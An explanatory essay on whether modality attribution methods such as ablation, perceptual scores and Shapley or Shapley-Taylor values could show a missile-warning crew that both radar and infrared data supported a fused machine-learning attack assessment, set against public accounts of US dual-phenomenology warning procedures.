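# Attributing a Fused Missile-Attack Assessment to Its Radar and Infrared Inputs

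## How two kinds of sensor confirm a missile attack

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a missile launch with two sensors that detect different physical effects. The United States uses infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground-based radars, which detect the missile's echo some minutes later. A ground fire can look like a rocket motor in infrared, and falling space debris can look like a warhead on radar, but few things other than a missile produce both signals in the right order and place.

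Machine learning complicates the practice because a model can combine both streams of data into one output, such as a 95 percent probability of attack, without showing which sensor produced it. The radar data may have confirmed the infrared detection or contributed nothing. Modality attribution methods estimate how much each kind of input, or *modality*, influenced such an output. Whether a warning crew could use these methods to check that both sensors supported an attack assessment depends on what the crew needs to confirm under the existing warning system.

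### From launch to the command posts

In October 1980, two senators reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee on a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), publicly described the American warning sequence in detail. Satellites first detect the infrared signature of the burning motor shortly after launch, and the system compares it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then provide a second source of data by tracking a physical object. Pave Paws would be the first radar to detect a missile launched from a submarine off the east or west coast, within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would be the first to detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), several minutes later.

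An ICBM takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) divides the flight into a boost phase of 3 to 5 minutes, while the motor burns, a midcourse phase of up to 20 minutes, and a terminal phase that generally lasts less than a minute. On these figures, the two kinds of sensor mostly observe different parts of the flight. Infrared sensors detect the motor's plume, which is gone after about five minutes, and the radars may not have acquired the ICBM by then. Until they do, infrared is the only evidence, and waiting for radar confirmation uses up part of the 30 minutes.

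A submarine-launched missile leaves less time. Hart and Goldwater did not give its flight time, but they pointed out that such missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might not stay in working order for long. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an aerospace think tank, warned that China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that US ground radars cannot track soon enough to provide warning.

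When a sensor reports something ambiguous or threatening, the command posts confer. In 1980 these were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Air Command; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate. A *missile display conference* comes first and ends when the NORAD commander judges whether the data show a threat. If a threat looks possible, a *threat assessment conference* brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference*, which had never been convened as of October 1980, would bring in the President.

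The first stage had many detections to evaluate. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences, a little over four a day, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first six months of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences, nearly twelve a day, and 69 for possible threats. According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference followed either a sensor's response to a real physical phenomenon or a change in the sensors' configuration. Broken electronics were a separate and much rarer problem. A detector sensitive enough to miss no launch will also respond to many things that are not launches, and the senators called balancing sensitivity against these false detections "a continuing problem".

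Over those eighteen months, only four events reached a threat assessment conference. One was a real launch of four Soviet submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training, in which one missile generated an unusual forecast of the area under threat. In another, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body close to falling out of orbit and generated a false launch and impact report. The other two started in computers rather than sensors. One was caused by simulated attack data that somebody fed into the NORAD computers by mistake in November 1979, and the other by a bad computer chip in June 1980.

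Dual phenomenology should catch errors like the one at Mount Hebo, since a spent rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. It protects against false alarms because the two sensors go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given hour an infrared sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of a false detection and a radar has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of both in the same hour is 1 in 100,000. But this multiplication is valid only while each sensor's evidence has to meet its own threshold independently. If a satellite report makes the radar operator more willing to call a faint echo a missile, or if one faulty computer corrupts both data streams, the second sensor's confirmation is much weaker evidence than it appears.

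### What the 2011 instruction adds

A later description comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. STRATCOM released a redacted copy in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. In a July 2026 commentary, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, the institute's director, Hayes (2026), cautions that a newer instruction may have superseded this one but argues that the basic design remains relevant. The 2011 architecture used infrared data from two generations of satellites. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the older generation, the Defense Support Program, in September 2026.

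The instruction divides warning into three steps. *Detection* means picking out an event, such as a launch, from the known satellite population and background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. *Discrimination* means analyzing the location, direction and other characteristics of events to separate those that threaten US interests from those that do not. *Notification* means sending the result to the command centers. Operators can balance their ability to perform these steps against the rate of anomalous reports, but STRATCOM acknowledges that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". For attacks on North America, the NORAD commander is then responsible for the assessment.

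STRATCOM uses the term "warning coverage" for the system's capability to detect ICBM and submarine launches with both kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology). This measure combines a rating for the infrared system with one for the radar system. Red means that the system covers less than 25 percent of a defined threat area, yellow means 25 to 74.9 percent, and green means 75 percent or more.

A green radar rating means that radars cover most of the area. It doesn't indicate whether any radar has detected the missile in question or how strongly the radar data point to an attack. Both ratings could be green during an alert based entirely on satellite data.

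Theater warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and allies in a region. For an area to count as green, it also requires complete "stereo" infrared coverage, meaning that two infrared sensors view the area from different angles. Stereo viewing helps determine the missile's position and path. It is not dual phenomenology, because both sensors detect heat, and a hot object that produces a plume-like signal in one may well do so in the other.

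Theater and strategic warning also differ in how they balance speed against certainty. Strategic warning goes to the President, and the instruction requires it to be "unambiguous". Theater missiles arrive quickly, so theater commanders have adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one, even though this means more false reports. In peacetime, a theater operator must take two separate actions to release a missile event message, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis or war.

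Hayes doubts that the strategic standard is attainable. He argues that real information usually arrives degraded, and that procedures that assume otherwise are "often misleading if not delusional". That seems right of sensor data, and it makes the second kind of sensor more important. If neither stream is unambiguous, the case for a strategic warning has to rest on their agreement. A theater crew with only a few minutes to respond may reasonably act on infrared alone.

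### AI in US missile warning in late 2026

Public evidence shows AI being applied to work related to strategic warning, with plans to involve it more directly. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. Its most concrete example of machine learning in warning is software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Such a filter affects the information operators receive but does not make the threat assessment.

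Observers differ on how fast AI is entering nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, with some progress in cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expressed more alarm in September, writing in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise and could influence how leaders interpret warnings. But it names no warning system that uses AI, and its examples (intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support) overlap considerably with the areas where Scharre and Depp see the Pentagon concentrating. Hayes writes that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the modernized warning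 system, but this is a supposition.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a better point when it questions what human control amounts to if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, as Scharre and Depp recount. Such a commitment covers the decision to use a weapon, but it does not address how much of the decision-maker's assessment came from a model.

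The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, has asked companies to propose a system that would combine radar and infrared data in one alert. The request is for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with submissions due on September 24, 2026. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, the software would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports, and would generate "confidence-scored alerts". It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst or straight into an automated workflow.

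Missile defense is moving in the same direction as missile warning. Its largest project is Golden Dome, a planned system of sensors and weapons to protect the US homeland. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command-and-control system. In August, DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the program's first large tests aimed to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon has not published the architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether any part of it reduces radar and infrared data to a single learned score.

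None of these sources shows a learned model issuing the strategic attack assessment, but one could exist, since much of the relevant work is secret. On the public record, a model that combines data from the two sensors into one attack score is still a prospect. It resembles what the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for, but neither NORAD nor STRATCOM has said that it runs one.

### One score and four questions

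A *fused model* takes several modalities and gives one output. Its *fused score* is the output for "attack", and the *alert threshold* is the score above which the system reports an attack. The score can be a probability *p* or the corresponding log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50 percent and 2.2 at 90 percent. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If the infrared and radar data are independent of each other once the truth about the attack is fixed, Bayes' rule gives:

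log-odds of attack = starting log-odds + infrared term + radar term

Each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that sensor's data given an attack divided by their probability given no attack. A learned model may not have this additive form, and much of the difficulty of attribution comes from models that don't. But even the additive form shows why "did radar contribute?" is a bad question to ask about a fused score.

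An invented model has starting log-odds of −6, a probability of about a quarter of one percent, and an alert threshold of 90 percent. In every case below, the infrared data add 9 to the log-odds, and only the radar data differ.

| Radar situation | Radar term | Fused score | Did radar data arrive? | Did the model use them? | Did they push toward "attack"? | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
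| The radar link is down | none | 3.0 (95%) | no | no | no | no |
| Data arrive but have no effect on the output | 0 | 3.0 (95%) | yes | no | no | no |
| Data count slightly against an attack | −0.5 | 2.5 (92%) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Data count slightly for an attack | +1 | 4.0 (98%) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Data count strongly for an attack | +9 | 12.0 (over 99.99%) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

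The system reports an attack in all five cases, although in one of them the radar evidence counts against an attack. Where the radar term is +1, a crew member could truthfully say that radar supported the assessment, but the radar data alone would have given an attack probability of 0.7 percent.

The four questions call for different kinds of evidence. Link status and message logs show whether radar data arrived, and checking them requires no theory of the model. Often no data will have arrived for an innocent reason, because the radars have nothing to report in the first minutes after a launch. The model used the radar data if the fused score would have been different had the data been different. A model can receive a good radar track and give the same output as it would without one, perhaps because infrared data were enough to get the right answer throughout its training. To show whether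 the data pushed toward "attack", a method must report the direction of the effect as well as its size.

Whether the radar data would have been enough alone depends on the alert threshold. An assessment has *separate support* if each sensor's evidence would cross that threshold on its own. This condition is the closest to the logic of dual phenomenology, because the small chance of a double false alarm depends on each sensor reaching the threshold without the other's data.

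Requiring each sensor to support the warning separately is open to a serious objection, because one reason to fuse sensors is to catch an attack that neither could establish alone. If the infrared and radar terms in the invented model were +4.5 each, the fused score would be 3.0, the same 95 percent as before, but either sensor alone would give only 18 percent. A crew that required separate support would discard that alert, even though it might be correct. For theater warning, where commanders already accept false reports in exchange for time, discarding it looks like a mistake. The decision is harder for strategic warning, because discarding the alert could mean missing a real attack, while passing it on would give the President a warning that neither sensor could justify alone.

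Neither Hart and Goldwater nor the passages of SI 534-16 that Hayes quotes give a numerical threshold for the strength of the second sensor's evidence. They refer to *detection* by both kinds of sensor, which could be read leniently to mean any radar track roughly where the satellites predict one. Radar data might then count as confirmation if they arrive, affect the score and push it toward "attack" by some minimum amount. A strict reading would require separate support. A crew would need to choose between these readings before it could use an attribution figure as confirmation.

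## Removing one sensor and rerunning the model

The most direct way to find out whether radar data affected a fused score is *ablation*, which means removing one modality, rerunning the model and recording how the output changes. For a missile alert, an analyst first records the fused score with both sensors' data in place. The analyst then replaces the radar data with a *reference input*, such as zeros or an average radar picture, and reruns the same model with the infrared data unchanged. The difference between the two scores is the drop from removing radar. Restoring the radar data and replacing the infrared data gives the drop from removing infrared. The choice of reference input can change both results, but it is simplest to begin by assuming that the reference input is equivalent to having no data.

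Two sensors allow only four runs of this kind: with neither sensor's data, with infrared alone, with radar alone and with both. Let *N*, *I*, *R* and *B* be the model's outputs in those four runs. Removing radar leaves infrared alone, so the two drops are:

drop from removing radar = *B* − *I*

drop from removing infrared = *B* − *R*

The figure that seems to measure radar therefore compares the model's full output with its output from infrared alone. It includes no run on radar data alone. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for analyzing how medical models fail when an input is missing, points out that with two modalities "dropping one equals using the other". It calls attribution for single cases partly degenerate for that reason.

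More elaborate methods that remove whole sensors have the same limit, because they can only combine the same four numbers in different ways. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts the sizes of the two drops into shares. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) adds and subtracts a model's accuracy under the same four conditions to score each modality's contribution and the cooperation between modalities. Shapley values are another such combination. Treating each radar site as a separate modality would allow more runs, but checking whether radar as a whole confirmed the alert would still depend only on *N*, *I*, *R* and *B*.

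### Four toy rules

Suppose a model's output ranges from 0 to 1 and, for one alert, is 0 with neither sensor (*N*) and 1 with both (*B*). Four simple fusion rules fit these values and differ only in their output for one sensor alone.

| Fusion rule | Infrared alone | Radar alone | Both | Drop from removing infrared | Drop from removing radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
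| Either sufficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Infrared only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When either sensor alone is sufficient for the alert, the two support it separately, which is the strongest confirmation two sensors can give. But ablation gives zero for both, because the alert stands when either one is removed. A crew that took a drop of zero to mean "this sensor did not matter" would conclude that neither sensor supported the alert, even though it has the most support of any in the table.

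The radar drop is also zero under the infrared-only rule, where the model ignores radar. A radar drop of zero therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish an alert that radar fully confirms from one that it does not confirm at all. The infrared drop is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. This is awkward because a crew that wants to know about radar has to look at the number labeled "infrared".

Converting the drops into shares creates further problems. In the formula that Wei and colleagues use, radar's share is |*B* − *I*| divided by |*B* − *I*| + |*B* − *R*|, apart from a scaling factor. When either sensor alone is sufficient, this is zero divided by zero. The shares are 50 percent each both when the model requires both sensors and when it takes half its score from each, although one sensor alone gives 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The formula also discards the sign, so radar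 data that count against an attack get the same share as data that count equally for one.

Drops of 1 and 1 are ambiguous too. They could come from two faint signals that are enough for an alert only when combined, or from a model that learned the dual-phenomenology rule in training and gives no alert without both sensors, however strong the evidence from one. A crew would want to treat those two alerts very differently, but the model's four outputs are the same in both cases.

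Real fused scores would fall between 0 and 1, but a probability scale distorts the drops in the same direction, making them larger when neither sensor could justify the alert alone. In the invented model from the previous section, if infrared and radar each add 9 to the log-odds, removing radar lowers the probability of attack by less than 5 points. If each adds only 4.5, too little to cross the alert threshold alone, removing radar lowers it by 77 points. If infrared adds 9 and radar adds only 1, removing radar lowers the probability by 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from the drop when radar could have justified the alert alone.

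Measuring the drops in log-odds fixes this for the invented model, but only because that model adds its evidence, which makes the radar drop equal to the radar term (9, 4.5 or 1). A trained network can level off on the log-odds scale too. For instance, if it gives 3.0 whenever at least one sensor shows a clear missile, both drops are zero again when both sensors show one.

### Two causes, each of them enough

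Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes, any of which would have been enough to produce it. Overdetermination is a standard problem for counterfactual theories of causation, which explain "c caused e" through conditionals of the form "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). The best-known of these theories is David Lewis's, from 1973. Ablation applies the same test to a model, so it also fails when an effect is overdetermined.

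Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the failure with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so on the simple test none of the eleven voters caused the victory. They solve this by letting other facts change first. If five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. They define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each of the winner's voters has degree 1/6 in the 11–0 election and degree 1 in a 6–5 election. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

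*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses two of the toy rules in a different setting, where lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If either is enough to start a fire, the fire variable is the maximum of the lightning and match variables. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the fire variable is the minimum. By the definition above, lightning and match each have a degree of 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

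For an alert, radar's degree is 1 if removing the radar data would cancel the alert. It is 1/2 if the alert would survive losing either sensor's data alone but not both. Otherwise it is 0. Radar therefore gets 1/2 when either sensor is sufficient and 0 when the model uses only infrared. Removing only the radar data could not distinguish these two cases. Under the half-from-each rule, radar's degree is 1 if the alert threshold is above 0.5 and 1/2 if the threshold is 0.5 or lower.

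A lower degree of responsibility can be better. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance, since the failure of a component with a degree of 1 would change the outcome. If two sensors each have a degree of 1/2, the alert would stand even if one of them had been wrong, which is the reason for having two. The measure also seems closer to how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events to one another, describes experiments in which people judged how responsible individuals in a group were for a result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted those judgments better than the simple counterfactual test did. If crew members think the same way, they will tend to read an ablation figure as a degree of responsibility, and they will be wrong when either sensor alone would have been enough to trigger the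 alert.

The measure has its own weaknesses. It considers only whether there is an alert, not the score, so radar data that alone would give 91 percent count the same as data that would give 99.9 percent. It also depends on how much detail the analyst puts into the causal model. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model records only who threw, each of them gets 1/2, but if it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy gets 0.

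Warning software could have the same structure as the detailed version. A program might check infrared first and process radar data only if infrared falls short of the threshold. Its four outputs would match the either-sufficient rule exactly, even though it would not have processed the radar data on an alert that infrared triggered. Ablation cannot reveal this, but that may not matter much for separate support, because rerunning the program without infrared forces it to process the radar data, and *R* then shows whether those data would have been enough.

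### Masking the deployed model or training a new one

An output "without radar" can come from *masking*, which keeps the deployed model and replaces its radar input, or from *retraining*, which builds a new model that has never had radar data. Bui and colleagues chose masking for their medical models. They argue that hospitals need to know what their existing model does when an input is missing, whereas retraining shows how good a model built for one modality can be.

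*VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models that combine an image with a table of data, defines two measures that can disagree sharply. The *contribution ratio* is the rise in the model's error when one modality's internal representation is replaced with its average over the training data, divided by the sum of the absolute changes in error for the two modalities. A negative ratio means that the model did better without that modality. The *informativeness ratio* compares the best separately trained image model with the best separately trained table model.

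On one task, predicting a patient's respiratory rate from a chest X-ray and medical records, the best image-only model had a root-mean-square error of 4.2 and the best table-only model 7.9, so the X-ray was the more informative input. But four models designed to fuse images with tables had errors between 9.0 and 9.7, and masking the X-ray made all four more accurate. For three of them, so did masking the table. These single removals alone would suggest that neither input was useful, but when Jia and colleagues removed both (the *N* run), the average error rose to 19.2. They conclude that each input carries useful information but that the second tends to interfere with a model that already has the first. Whether or not that explanation is right, removing one modality at a time was badly misleading here, and only the *N* run showed this.

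A model's design can also produce disagreement. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, generated artificial data in which the correct label depended on whether two inputs had the same sign, so neither input was useful alone. A small neural network learned the rule perfectly, and scrambling either input cut its accuracy from 100 percent to about 50 percent, which is chance. A logistic regression, which cannot represent a product of two inputs, stayed near chance whether or not the inputs were scrambled. The data were equally informative in both cases, which shows that masking measures how a particular model uses its data.

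Retraining is better at exposing shortcuts in the training data. Gat and colleagues also studied a task in which a model receives a video, a question and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. Their fused model was right 67.4 percent of the time, and scrambling the video lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. A model they trained on the proposed answers alone scored slightly higher, at 68.7 percent, because correct answers tended to be worded positively and incorrect ones negatively. If an infrared-only model matched a fused missile-warning model on all the training data, that would be a similar cause for concern, because the fused model would have had little reason to learn to use radar.

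During an alert, masking is the relevant test of what the deployed model did. But a crew may care at least as much about whether the radar data really indicate a missile. A separately trained radar model could provide evidence of that even if the fused model had ignored radar entirely, so its output would not show how much radar contributed to the fused score.

### One alarm and an average over many

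Researchers usually apply ablation to a whole dataset, as in the well-known *perceptual score* of Gat and colleagues. To test a modality, they replace its data in each case with the same modality's data from a randomly chosen other case. The score for one case is the model's original result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the fraction of swaps after which it is right. They average this over the test set and divide by either the model's accuracy or the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

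The method can show that a model barely uses an input, even when its answers are accurate. One leading model for answering questions about pictures got 83.1 percent of yes/no questions right, and 82.5 percent when researchers gave it the wrong pictures, so it was hardly using the pictures.

A low score does not always mean that the model makes little use of an input. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that the score will be close to zero on an easy task that a model can do with any of its modalities, which is the either-sufficient problem across a whole dataset. Normalizing makes small scores comparable between tasks, but a score of zero stays zero. A modality's score can also change with the quality of the modality it is paired with. When a model counted the people in a crowd from a photograph and a sound recording, the sound scored 9.2 percent with high-quality photographs and 23.9 percent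 with poor ones. (The published accuracy figures imply about 14 percent for the poor photographs, which is still an increase.) A radar's score would likewise depend on how clear the infrared data was in the test cases.

Even the score for a single case cannot be calculated during an alert, because it requires the true answer. An analyst could use the model's own output in place of the truth. The score would then be the fraction of radar swaps that cancel the alert, which is ordinary one-case ablation with many reference inputs. This score is usable, but it has all the problems of the toy rules.

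A good average score, calculated in advance, cannot establish the radar's part in a particular alert, because the same average is compatible with very different individual cases. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live ammunition, though none of them knows which. Averaged over the possibilities, each marksman's responsibility for the death is 1/10, but in the actual shooting one marksman's responsibility is 1 and the other nine have none. Similarly, if radar data were decisive in 30 percent of test cases and irrelevant in the rest, the crew could not tell from the average which kind of case they were facing.

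Missile warning poses a worse problem because real records, such as those Hart and Goldwater described, contain no attacks. Always answering "no attack" is therefore perfectly accurate on such a dataset. One version of the perceptual score divides by the gap between that answer's accuracy and perfect accuracy, which is zero here, so the score is undefined. The undivided score doesn't help either, because shuffling a sensor's data only swaps one harmless reading for another. If the model correctly rejects every case before and after shuffling, both sensors score zero.

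If the model uses radar on such data, it does so mostly to reject false infrared detections. When a ground fire triggers an infrared detection, the radars find nothing and the fused score falls. A radar input could get a high average score this way even if the model never learned to treat a radar track as evidence of an attack. The crew needs to check whether the model learned this, and the data don't test it.

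Developers can add simulated attacks, but the average score then depends on how the simulator depicts them. If every simulated missile produces a bright plume and a clean radar track, either sensor will usually be sufficient and both will score close to zero. Results also depend on which data the shuffling substitutes. Hu and colleagues argue that substituting data from a case of the same class and from a case of a different class push the perceptual score in opposite directions and partly cancel, so they recommend reporting the two effects separately. For an alert, that would mean one figure for replacing the radar data with data from another attack and one for replacing them with data from a harmless event. Only the second replacement removes radar's support for the alert, and the first requires attack data.

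The contribution ratio in *VT-Bench* is likewise an average over a dataset and requires the true answers. It also depends on what replaces the missing data. When Jia and colleagues tried three other reference inputs, the sign of the ratio agreed with the original only 63.4 percent of the time. Gat and colleagues list "a false sense of security" as one of the two limitations of their own score, and it would be the main one in missile warning.

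### Failures near the threshold and far from it

*Loud or Silent?* goes further than most work on missing inputs by examining individual cases and how far each wrong output falls from the decision threshold. Its models use an ultrasound recording (an echocardiogram, or echo) and an electrical one (an ECG) to estimate what percentage of its blood the heart's main pumping chamber ejects with each beat. A result of 40 percent or below leads to a referral for heart failure, so the decision depends on comparing a continuous output with a threshold, as in a warning system.

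Each modality's *leave-one-out value* is the model's average error without it minus the average error with everything present. In each case, the modality whose removal increases the error more gets the "win". The framework then identifies the cases in which the model made the right referral decision with both inputs but the wrong one after losing an input. It calls the failure *loud* if the new output is close to the threshold, where a doctor might take a second look, and *silent* if it is far on the wrong side, where nothing would seem wrong.

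To test the method, Bui and colleagues generated artificial data for which they knew the right attribution. The echo carried most of the information, except in about 18 percent of cases, where it carried none and the model had to rely on the ECG. Over 12 random repetitions, the echo's leave-one-out value averaged 5.5 percentage points and the ECG's 1.8, and the echo's was higher every time. They call this validation "circular by construction", since they planted the pattern they then recovered, but they note that real data have no known right answer for individual cases.

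The method ranked the two modalities correctly 12 times out of 12, but its results for individual cases are less reassuring, and each missile alert is an individual case. The echo won 67 percent of cases and the ECG won 33 percent, although the ECG was the planted source of information in only about 18 percent. So in at least 15 percent of all cases, the weaker modality won while the stronger one was working normally. Some of these wins may be fair, because a weak input can be closer to the truth by luck.

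Losing the more useful input also didn't make failures more likely to be silent. Losing the echo raised the average error three times as much as losing the ECG, but about 31 percent of failures were silent without the echo and 32 percent without the ECG.

The only result on real patients is preliminary and comes from a single run with 245 test cases. The average error was 10.3 points with both inputs, 18.6 without the echo and 15.1 without the ECG. Bui and colleagues had not yet run the case-by-case analysis on these data. The effect of removing an input depends heavily on which output is measured. Removing the ECG raised the average error by almost half but barely affected how well the model ranked patients for referral. The ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

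In missile warning, the loud–silent split would be more useful for planning than during an alert. Developers could remove the radar input in simulated attacks and see whether the fused score falls to 85 percent, just under a 90 percent threshold, or to 3 percent. A crew would probably recheck a score of 85 percent, but 3 percent would look like a quiet hour. Because nearly all low scores are correct, the score's distance from the threshold would give the crew no reason to suspect an error.

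## Dividing the credit with Shapley values

When either sensor alone is enough for an alert, ablation gives zero for both, because it only measures what each sensor adds to the other. The *Shapley value* is a sensor's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the sensors can be added, so it also counts what a sensor adds when it comes first. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, and researchers who apply it to models still call the inputs "players".

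Two sensors can be added in two orders. If infrared comes first, the output goes from *N* (neither) to *I* (infrared alone) to *B* (both), so radar adds *B* − *I*, its ablation drop. If radar comes first, it adds *R* − *N*. The Shapley values are the averages:

radar's value = ½[(*R* − *N*) + (*B* − *I*)]

infrared's value = ½[(*I* − *N*) + (*B* − *R*)]

The orders are only a device for the calculation and have nothing to do with satellites detecting a launch before radars do. For *n* modalities, let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the modalities in the set *S* carry real data. The value of modality *i* is then a weighted sum over every set *S* that leaves *i* out:

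φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Hu and colleagues list four properties and say that only this division has all of them. The credits add up to the whole change in output, *B* − *N* (efficiency). Two modalities that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit (symmetry). A modality that adds the same amount whatever else is present gets that amount, so one that never changes the output gets zero (dummy). If two models' outputs are added together, so are the credits (additivity).

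Shapley values improve on ablation because they distinguish a model that ignores radar from one for which radar alone would have been enough. Under the infrared-only rule from the previous section, infrared gets 1 and radar gets 0. When either sensor is sufficient, each gets 0.5.

Each sensor also gets 0.5 when the model requires both sensors or takes half its score from each. Under all three rules, infrared alone and radar alone give the same output, so symmetry requires equal credits, and efficiency requires them to add up to 1. Any method with those two properties must return 50/50, even without estimation error. An even split therefore can't show whether the sensors confirmed each other, because it occurs both when either sensor alone could justify the alert and when the alert needs both.

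### What the sensors add together

The *interaction term* is the part of the output change that the sensors' separate effects do not add up to:

interaction = *B* − *I* − *R* + *N*

The interaction term equals what radar adds after infrared (*B* − *I*) minus what radar adds alone (*R* − *N*). A positive term means radar has more effect once the infrared data are in place. A negative term means it has less, because the infrared data have already produced some of the same effect.

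*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed a version of the Shapley value that reports interactions separately. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its form for two modalities. Infrared gets *I* − *N*, radar gets *R* − *N*, and the interaction is a separate term. The three numbers add up to *B* − *N*. A sensor's ordinary Shapley value is its own term plus half the interaction.

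| Fusion rule | Shapley values (infrared, radar) | Infrared's own term | Radar's own term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Either sufficient | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Half from each | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Infrared only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley–Taylor terms distinguish all four rules using the same four runs. The ordinary Shapley value obscured the differences by splitting the interaction equally between the two inputs.

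The sign of the interaction is counterintuitive. When two sensors confirm each other as strongly as possible, the interaction is −1, which corrects for counting the same support twice. It is highest when neither sensor could justify the alert alone. Hu and colleagues call the same quantity, calculated on accuracy, "cooperation". That name could mislead a crew, who would probably not read a score of −1 as strong confirmation.

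### How methods lose the sign

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) presents InterSHAP, a method developed for medical models that reports interactions as a percentage. It uses whole modalities as the players and the model's class probabilities as the score. With two modalities, it calculates the same three terms as Shapley–Taylor, takes their absolute values and divides the interaction term by their sum.

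Without the sign, very different alerts can have identical shares. Under the either-sufficient rule the terms are 1, 1 and −1, so infrared, radar and the interaction each get a third. They also each get a third in a model that gives 1/3 with either sensor alone and 1 with both, because its terms are 1/3, 1/3 and +1/3. With a 90 percent alert threshold, either sensor alone could have triggered the alert in the first model, but the second model requires both. Hasić and colleagues also convert their terms into shares for display, but they warn that "absolute values hide these signs and any cancellation" and keep the signed terms for analysis.

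Wenderoth and colleagues' own results show the same loss. They trained a small network on artificial data in which both inputs carried the same information, and InterSHAP attributed 38.6 percent of the network's behavior to interactions. Hu and colleagues' signed cooperation measure gave −47.1 for the same setup. Someone who saw only the 38.6 percent might conclude that the network needed both inputs.

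InterSHAP's score for a whole dataset can also hide interactions, because it averages the signed interaction over all cases before dropping the sign. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this so that opposing effects would cancel and not inflate the score. Suppose a warning model requires both sensors in half its alerts, while either sensor alone is enough in the other half. The interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero, and each sensor's own term averages 0.5. A dataset in which every alert took half its score from each sensor would give the same averages. InterSHAP's single-case version avoids this cancellation but still drops the sign.

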